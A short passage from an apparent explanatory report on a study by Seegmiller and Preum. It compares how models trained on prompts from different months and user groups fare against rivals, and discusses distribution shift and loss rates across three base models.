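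The amount of shift does not explain the differences between the rows. Prompts from other user groups were more similar to the training prompts than prompts from later months were, yet the models lost about twice as often on them. One likely reason is that the comparison over time is milder, because a model trained on the first three months and a rival trained on the first six both learned from the early prompts, whereas different user groups share no training prompts. In the comparison over time, longer delays were associated with both more shift and more losses.

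The loss rates between user groups were similar for all three base models, from 85% to 89%, so the largest model had no clear advantage. But Seegmiller and Preum compared each model only with another built from the same base. Their results therefore show that training on the right users' prompts matters, but they don't show whether the best model for one group of users is also the best for another.
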